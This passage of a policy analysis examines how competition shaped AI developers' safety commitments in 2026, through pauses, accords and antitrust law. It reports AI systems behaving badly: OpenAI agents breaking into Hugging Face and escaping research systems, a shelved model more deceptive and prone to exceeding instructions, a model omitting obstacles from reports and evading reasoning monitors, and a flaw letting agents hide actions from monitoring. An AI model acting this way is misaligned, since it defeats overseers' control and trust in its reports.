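The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause of this kind. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two levels of serious danger, without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes in the risks created by other developers.

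OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is safety, since restricting its model prevents less harm if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But a company worried about losing customers would want much the same clause, so readers cannot tell from it which concern mattered more.

The conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't rule it out. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10. If OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully might stop this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

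The clause might also encourage rivals to be careful. A developer has less to gain from weakening its safeguards if it knows OpenAI may respond, just as a cheat in the repeated game gains less if its rival will retaliate. This works only if rivals can see what OpenAI is doing, which the public announcement helps them do. However, the framework also gives OpenAI a less public way to reach a similar result. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce an adjustment each time.

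Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the two-developer game, a company that expects to earn 1 if it is careful alone would make the same decision. Armstrong and colleagues would also predict it, since the leader in their model can be more careful when the runner-up is further behind.

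Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In its own framework that month, Meta set its thresholds by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count.

These policies show that developers want permission to respond to competitors. A company may never use that permission, so the policies are not evidence of how often competition changes what a company does.

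### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement with rivals. This suggests that going fast is not always the best choice.

OpenAI acted first after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and tightened its monitoring of the model.

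OpenAI acknowledged that its pause did not halt all research. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while its largest planned runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI began releasing Astra a few days later.

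In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

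OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment tests. According to an account by OpenAI's head of safety systems, reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson credited the company for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

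Anthropic's slowdowns were also limited. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic later told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pre-training, the first and usually longest part of training, to improve safety. Neither company announced a general halt.

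### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not publish a total. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If a developer spent $100 million running models in training and testing, monitoring all of it would add about $20 million. Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

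The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and did not cover all of OpenAI's work. Shelving GPT-6.1 may also have cost less than it appears. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales that a better version would have brought. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after dropping 6.1.

After holding back one version, OpenAI competed hard with the next. It released the new model just days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also advertised that the model had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work.

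GPT-6.2 Astra's test results suggest that OpenAI had not set a much higher standard for alignment. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading the systems that monitor a model's reasoning. He argues that similar scores mean a developer is falling behind on alignment as models become more capable. However, the new model may still have been safer than the version OpenAI shelved, since these results compare it with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

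### A lead, liability or fear of accidents

A company with a comfortable lead can wait without being overtaken. This might help explain why OpenAI slowed down in August, when it had an unreleased model that it considered a large advance on its previous one. It explains events in September less well, because by then Astra was on the market and Bloomberg described OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle". It also can't explain why both companies slowed down in August, since they can't both have been comfortably ahead of each other. Each may have found it easier to slow down because the other was doing so, but there is no sign that they had agreed to. Amodei did not publicly call for a coordinated pace until September, and competition law may limit what rivals can arrange.

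OpenAI's choice of what to pause is consistent with concern about legal liability. It first stopped work that let models reach outside systems, and it resumed frontier training after cutting off internet access. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any that were harmed might make a claim. Further intrusions could also have strengthened the case for regulation or driven away customers. These consequences fall on the company responsible, and they are the kind that lower the payoff for going fast from 10 to 7.

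The shelved release looks more like ordinary quality control. OpenAI complained that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authorisation well enough or communicate properly with users about its work. A bank would not want to buy such a model even if it posed no danger to anyone else. Shelving it served both safety and sales, so outsiders can learn little from the decision about what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were profitable.

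Some people at the companies appear to fear something worse than lawsuits. Employees of both companies described unreleased models that were more capable and harder to control, according to Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, Exame reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four days earlier, acknowledged that the company's safety requirements were slowing its releases. The company had also promised to slow or stop development if it could not make a system sufficiently safe. Fear of a catastrophe could have been one of OpenAI's reasons, but the pauses are weak evidence for it, since the intrusions alone were reason enough to stop and repair the systems.

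The pauses contradict the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer always does better by going fast. They fit a game in which some accidents would hurt the company responsible so badly that it will stop, at least briefly, to prevent them. Anthropic's slowdowns also came after it had withdrawn its pledge to pause, so it proved more cautious than its policy made it look. The danger that competition will weaken safety is probably greatest where the harm would fall mainly on outsiders or appear only years later, because a developer that waits then bears all the losses from the delay but receives only part of the benefit.

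The companies have discussed keeping their most advanced models inside the laboratory, according to Exame. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, although Anthropic told Axios that it would not eliminate the risks. Rivals would also take longer to see how far a developer had got, which can make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outside checks don't yet make up for that lost visibility. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

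## Wide membership or strict terms: the 2026 negotiations

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work in 2026 while their rivals were free to continue. Each would have risked less if its rivals had promised to slow down too. But a voluntary agreement has to suit every company that joins. In July the industry was discussing a body that could eventually keep unsafe models off the US market. By the end of September, six companies had signed a page of promises about their own controls.

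### The least willing signatory

If every company has to consent, an accord can only be as strict as the least willing company will accept. Negotiators who want stricter terms have to leave that company out. But a company outside the accord can release models sooner and take customers from the members, who then become less willing to accept strict terms.

Suppose six companies pose equal risks. If all of them signed, the strictest terms each would accept, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 and 8. Each company that stays out lowers every member's limit by 0.5. The table shows the results as the least willing members leave one by one. Total protection is the accord's strictness multiplied by the number of members, and outsiders count as zero.

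| Members | Limit of the least willing member | Reduction for outsiders | Strictest text they can agree on | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Five companies protect the public slightly more than six, because without the least willing company the rest can agree on stricter terms (2.5 instead of 2). The three most willing companies can agree on 3.5, but they protect the public less than all six do at 2, because half the industry is outside the accord. A single company can write the strictest terms for itself, but this protects the public least.

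The best group size depends on how much each outsider lowers the members' tolerance. If each lowered it by 1 instead of 0.5, five companies could agree only on 2, and including all six would be best. If outsiders didn't lower it at all, groups of five and three would tie for the best total, 15. The best size also depends on which company stays out. If the least willing company were twice as dangerous as each other company, and so counted double, the six-company text would be worth 14, more than the five-company text, which would still be worth 12.5.

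Companies can also sign more than one text. If all six accept a strictness of 2, and the two most willing also promise each other a strictness of 5, total protection is 18, more than any single text in the table provides.

Companies can't see each other's limits. A company that would accept a strictness of 5 has a reason to claim it can accept only 2, because the others may weaken the text to keep it in the agreement. The agreement can therefore end up weaker than even its least willing member would have accepted.

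### Why companies stay outside

An outsider often benefits from the precautions that others take. In Dawson and Segerson's 2008 model of polluting firms, those that join an agreement also make the outsiders' share of the pollution cuts to avoid a tax on every firm. Firms stop leaving to free-ride once another departure would make the agreement collapse and bring in the tax.

The AI companies faced no such tax. They were more like countries negotiating a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Scott Barrett, 1994) models such negotiations. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

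A simple model shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose six identical companies can take precautions, and each unit of precaution is worth 1 to every company because it makes an industry-wide scare less likely. Taking *q* units costs a company *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A company acting alone takes 1 unit, because anything further would add more to its costs than to its own gain. A group of *k* members counts the gain to all of them, so each member takes *k* units.

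With no agreement, each company's payoff is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. If all six join, each takes 6 units of precaution and gets 36 − 18 = 18. But if one then leaves, it takes only 1 unit while the other five take 5 each, so it gets 26 − 0.5 = 25.5. More companies leave for the same reason until three remain. Those three get 7.5 each and would get no more by leaving, while each outsider gets 11.5 and would drop to 10 by joining. The industry then takes 12 units of precaution in total, instead of the 36 it would take if all six stayed.

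Barrett found that a self-enforcing agreement can keep many members when full cooperation would achieve little more than acting separately, but only a few when it would achieve much more. The accord's six signatures are therefore easier to explain if it asked for little beyond what the companies would have done anyway. The comparison is loose because the countries Barrett studied don't compete for customers, and because a president asked the AI companies to sign.

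### Hassabis's plan

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls, though there was no agreed procedure for doing so. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after negotiating with the government. It said the talks had, in TechCentral's words, "no rules, protocol or playbook". OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

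Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published an alternative on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation funded by the brokerage industry. FINRA sets and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI. The body would first choose benchmarks, or standard tests of capability, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biological threats, and look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the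 tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and experts whom the companies also want to hire. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so developers couldn't tune their models to pass. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

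The plan offered a way to get both wide membership and strict terms. The tests would be voluntary at first, which made it easy to join. Making them compulsory later would have stopped any developer from gaining an advantage in the US market by staying out, and the least willing company could no longer have blocked strict terms. However, this depended on the government agreeing to the requirement.

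### Early support, and what it was worth

The plan won praise from rivals within a day. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called it important, and Altman signalled his support. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists other admirers, including Block co-founder Jack Dorsey and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". TechCentral noted that his company xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.

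None of these statements was binding. Hassabis had not settled who would appoint the board, and a developer could welcome the plan while expecting to change the parts it disliked. Musk had called the plan a starting point, which left him free to oppose what followed.

Amodei wanted stricter oversight than Hassabis. In June he had proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the difference as one of authority, because Amodei's agency could block releases from the start, while Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews.

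TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had a similar objection to voluntary schemes. He argued that a standard nobody has to follow is only a suggestion, and that comparable international bodies in finance worked because ignoring their standards carried real penalties.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy specialists described the unsolved problems. They compared an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis as a result. FINRA tries to limit this danger by having more public members than industry representatives on its board. The specialists proposed going further, so that industry would not fund the people who decide what "safe" means. They also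 warned that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and that a reviewer without guaranteed access can evaluate only what a company chooses to show it.

### The Treasury version and three objectors

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. It would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

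Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy banks, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted the government to treat them consistently. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. The funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were undecided.

Hassabis kept lobbying the White House during the summer. Many executives supported him, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk did not. In separate conversations with Trump, they questioned who would run the body and warned that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also said they preferred the administration's existing light-touch approach. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, attributed this account to people familiar with the matter. Trump did not agree to set up the body.

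The plan did not formally need every company's consent, but the objectors' access to Trump may have given each of them something close to a veto. White House officials complained that it was hard to build consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives could call the president directly.

Trump had been calling for faster AI development all summer, and he might have rejected the plan even if all the companies had supported a regulator. The unnamed sources say the three executives stalled the plan, but people who lost an argument inside the White House would have reason to blame outsiders.

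The dispute also shows a limit of the six-company example, which treats strictness as the only thing companies care about. A company might accept a demanding test from a neutral examiner and reject an easier one from a body that its rivals control. This could explain why Musk endorsed the idea in July and then opposed it. But if the executives had objected only to the choice of board members, they could have asked for different appointments. Their reported preference for a light touch suggests that they did not want the body on any likely terms.

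### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

While the regulator was stalled, Amodei (2026) proposed a measure that one company could take alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

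His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank.
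2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it would be to verify them.

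Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Embedded evaluators could also make the second step more likely, because developers that doubt each other's promises need some way to check them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that companies should set standards together without waiting for laws, and that this would go better with permanent evaluators.

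Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Musk replied, "Dario is right," but made no specific promise. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

This pledge goes further than the external audit in the accord. An evaluator who works at the company every day can see how staff behave under pressure to release a model, rather than just what the company has prepared for an auditor's yearly visit. OpenAI's promise made Anthropic's easier to keep, since Anthropic's closest rival would face the same scrutiny. As in the two-company row of the table, a small group had agreed on stricter terms than the whole industry would accept.

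The rest of the industry did not follow. Zuckerberg said that each lab should set its own pace, and Huang rejected calls for a pause, according to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese summary of American press reports. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump dismissed fears about AI as the latest hoax.

### Five days from dinner to accord

Zuckerberg raised the idea for the accord with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner on 24 September, then discussed a set of principles with Huang. According to the Vietnamese account, Business Insider reported that the three men stayed in touch to finish the text. Huang asked Pichai, Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Nadella to support Zuckerberg's draft. Five days after the dinner, Zuckerberg presented the text, about 300 words long, at Trump's lunch.

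Zuckerberg may not have written all of the accord. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). The final wording therefore can't show what the companies would have agreed on by themselves.

The executives had little time to weaken a strict draft by each striking something out, as the six-company example might suggest they did. A drafter who wants everyone to sign can save trouble by starting with terms that the most reluctant company will accept. Zuckerberg was well placed to do this because he was one of the most reluctant. NDTV reports that he and Huang were looking for principles that the major AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump, which gave them a reason to prefer modest terms from the outset.

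Wide agreement still did not produce wide membership. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had praised Hassabis's plan and Huang sought Nadella's support for the accord. The bosses of the chip maker Broadcom and the security company Palo Alto Networks also attended the lunch, according to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all*, but their companies did not sign either. Strict terms can hardly have kept any of these companies away. Some may have thought that promises about training frontier models did not concern them, though this is a less likely reason for Microsoft, which develops its own AI models.

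Amodei and Altman had wanted stricter terms, but both their companies signed. Refusing would not have made the text stricter, and they could still keep their own pledges after signing. The risk was that a weak shared promise would reduce the pressure on everyone else to do better.

### The plan and the accord compared

The accord covered many of the same risks as Hassabis's plan but left most decisions to the companies. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's terms at length.

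| | Hassabis's plan | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | One standards body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | A team inside each company and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| What they check | The model's dangerous abilities and behaviour | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| When | Up to 30 days before release | During training and deployment, with no check tied to release |
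| Who sets the standard | The standards body, with help from developers at first | Each company, with regular meetings to agree on standards |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry, through a common body | Not stated |
| If a model fails | At first, no stated penalty; later, no deployment in the US | The company fixes the problem; nothing bars release |
| Which companies | Any developer of a model that meets the benchmarks, foreign or American | Six signatories |
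| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | No provision |
| Company directors | No provision | An independent board committee receives reports |
| Future law | Compulsory once the tests have proved effective | It "may make sense" to write the steps into law |

The biggest difference is that the standards body would test a model for dangerous abilities, while an auditor under the accord would check whether the company's monitoring detects them. If the standards body found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could keep the model off the market under the later rules. Under the accord, an auditor could report that the company's monitoring had correctly detected the same ability, and the company could still release the model.

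The accord is wider in one respect because its controls apply during training, when a model may already be able to cause harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Hassabis's plan encouraged good security inside companies but put its main safeguard at the point of release. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have covered the earlier period too, and been more independent than a company's own staff.

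Some of the plan's stricter terms also might never have taken effect. Participation would have been voluntary at first, and the body could have delayed compulsory testing for years by deciding that its tests were not ready. A fair comparison weighs a light promise that six companies made against a stricter one that nobody had yet accepted.

### Who would gain from stricter rules?

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. If a rule makes production more expensive for rivals, they may raise their prices or sell less. The company that wanted the rule can then charge more or win customers. It profits if this gain exceeds its own cost of complying. Unlike a price war, the strategy doesn't require the company to lose money or drive anyone out of business.

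A company does not necessarily profit from a rule that burdens its rivals more. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer with 10 million subscribers $2 per subscriber a year and costs its rivals $6. If the rivals respond by raising prices, and the developer can raise its own price by $4 a year without losing customers, it makes an extra $20 million. If it can raise its price by only $1, its profit falls by $10 million.

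Vice President Vance made his "Trojan horse" remark in the week after Amodei's essay, and Baker Botts reports that the FTC chairman warned about a "moat". Both remarks reflect this kind of suspicion, but neither, as reported, comes with evidence that a particular company was trying to burden its competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar argument and relies largely on Amodei's financial interest in the outcome. That interest is a reason to examine his proposals carefully, but it does not show that they would hurt his rivals.

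Compliance costs alone are weak evidence for the suspicion. Hassabis's plan exempted models below the frontier, so most small developers would have paid nothing. Meta and xAI would probably have been covered, but both are large enough to afford a test. Among covered companies, a review would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If it cost $20 million, it would take 2% of $1 billion in revenue but only 0.04% of $50 billion. A 30-day wait, however, could hurt the leader most, since it gives competitors time to catch up.

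Someone speaking for Anthropic's position made a similar argument about the company's own proposals in a reply on X, which the newsletter The Code archived. They said Anthropic tries to slow the leading developers while giving smaller ones an advantage. They cited California's SB 53, a safety law that they said exempts companies below $500 million, and said Anthropic would prefer to limit the pace of only the very best models.

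Whether such limits would help Anthropic depends on how they worked. Suppose the leader's capability stands at 100, a follower's at 80, and each would normally gain 20 a year. If a rule limits both to a gain of 10, the leader stays 20 ahead. If it limits only the leader to 10, the gap falls to 10 within a year. Amodei's essay called for limits without specifying how each company's would be set, so competitors had some reason to worry about the details.

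The leading companies could more plausibly gain by controlling the standards body. Developers would have helped write the early tests, and tests based on how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work would have been easier for those three to pass. Such tests could also have been harder on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta and Nvidia both release open models. Hassabis wanted developers of open models to fix serious faults after release, as other developers would, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The plan included independent experts and a representative of open-source developers on the board, which would have reduced the risk of biased tests but not removed it.

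Smaller developers made a related complaint in August about a different scheme, the voluntary government reviews that Trump had ordered in June. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that open models appeared to be outside the scheme. That spared their developers the cost of a review, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. If a bank would pay $100 for a reviewed model and $90 for an equally good one without a review, a developer that spends $3 on the review earns $7 more than one without it, so an exemption from testing can harm the company that receives it. The same concern is relevant to Hassabis's plan, because he thought the frontier label would carry prestige.

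The theory fits the three objectors, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk, less well. They were resisting a rule that would have raised their own costs or those of Nvidia's customers, so they had an obvious commercial reason to object whether or not they planned to burden competitors. The accord they supported instead did little to raise anyone's costs. It was probably cheapest for companies that already had auditors and safety teams, and Meta may have had more to add than OpenAI or Anthropic.

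Zuckerberg's opposition to coordination on pace is harder to explain by self-interest alone. If Meta was behind the leaders, a slowdown that applied only to them would have helped it catch up. He may have expected the limits to apply to Meta too, or he may have believed what he said about each company choosing for itself.

### Earlier agreements

The accord was at least the fourth major text on AI safety that governments had asked developers to sign since 2023. The White House commitments came first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* to the British and South Korean governments. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign.

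| Text | Main safety terms | Signatories | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Internal and external testing before release, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft, public reports on capabilities | 15 companies by September 2023, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI | No prominent public refusal |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep it below them | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including all six that signed the accord | No prominent public refusal |
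| EU code of practice, 2025 | For the most capable models: risk assessments, external evaluation in many cases, and reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | More than 20 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter | Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and terms that it said went beyond the AI Act |
| The accord, 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies | No public refusal; Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended without signing |

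Strict terms don't always drive companies away. The accord had the least strict terms but also the fewest signatures. The Seoul commitments attracted more than three times as many companies, although they included a promise to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. That promise may have seemed easy to make at the time, because each company could choose its own thresholds and had until early 2025 to publish them.

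The EU code had even more detailed terms, and the law behind it probably explains why so many companies signed. A developer that refused would still have had to obey the AI Act and show its compliance another way, so signing may have been easier for most companies. In the six-company example, such a law would reduce the advantage of staying out, so members could accept stricter terms.

Meta signed all three texts that had no law behind them and refused the code, which fits the idea that legal force matters to it. But the code also had a chapter on copyright, and Meta complained about the wording, so legal force may not have been the deciding factor. The choice made by xAI, Musk's company, is easier to interpret because it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the others. It was willing to accept fairly strict safety terms from an outside regulator, which supports the view that Musk objected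 to Hassabis's standards body partly because of who might control it.

Microsoft and Amazon are exceptions to the simple trade-off between wide membership and strict terms, because they signed the first three texts but not the lightest one. Something other than strictness must have influenced them. They might have disliked the hurried drafting or the association with Trump, or seen no benefit in adding a seventh or eighth signature.

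Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four. Since they also seem the most willing to accept scrutiny, they might agree on stricter terms by setting up their own standards body than by negotiating with the whole industry. In the six-company example, the three most willing companies could agree on 3.5 instead of 2. But Meta and xAI would be outside the body and free to move faster. A body with only those three members would also confirm the objectors' fear about who would control the standards, and competition law might limit what it could decide.

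Four texts are weak evidence about the trade-off. They differ in strictness, but also in date, host government, legal backing and which companies officials invited. Because there are more differences than texts, nobody can tell which difference caused a company to sign or refuse. The texts are also not independent cases, because the same companies appear repeatedly and a company that signed one may have found it awkward to refuse the next.

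The table also leaves out agreements that failed before anyone could sign them, such as Hassabis's standards body. If strict proposals often fail at that stage, the agreements in the table will make the trade-off between wide membership and strict terms look weaker than it is. Early drafts and invitation lists would be better evidence, because they would show which terms were dropped as more companies joined and whether a missing company refused to sign or was never invited.

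## What competition law lets rivals agree on

The accord's signatories promised that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that this is the only place the text uses the word "will". It is also the only thing the companies promised to do together, and five of them sell competing models. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) lets rivals cooperate widely on safety but gives them much less room to agree on how fast they develop or release their products.

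### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so US courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. These agreements hurt customers so reliably that courts don't consider what benefits a particular one might have had.

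Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or keeping products off the market. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

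Under either test, a customer who wins a private suit normally receives three times the loss. If an unlawful agreement cost customers $200 million, they could recover $600 million and collect all of it from any one member. State attorneys general, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also sue, and the Justice Department can prosecute *per se* violations as crimes.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A developer that slows down on its own does not violate it, even if a rival happens to do the same, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2026.

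### Sharing incident reports

Competition law would probably allow rivals to promise to tell one another about safety failures. Suppose a developer finds that its agents escaped a test environment through a flaw in widely used software. A report describing the flaw and the fix would help other developers without affecting what they charge or sell.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 policy statement on computer security that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats. These rules may cover sharing information about an escape by AI agents when it involves hacking, but may not cover reports of a model that deceives its users.

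A report becomes risky when it also includes commercially sensitive details. If it reveals that the failure happened in a model due for release in March, rivals learn when they will face new competition and can plan their prices and launches around it. Lawyers would remove the date, along with anything about customers, costs or future training runs.

Developers already share some information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors collecting their models' answers to try to copy the models. Ten days later Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said his team wanted to be sure companies did not run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*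 (2026).

### A common audit standard

Courts generally judge technical standards by their effects on competition, because a shared standard can help buyers compare products. Courts would probably uphold an AI audit standard if it were based on evidence and open to comment from outsiders. Two old cases show how such a standard could break competition law.

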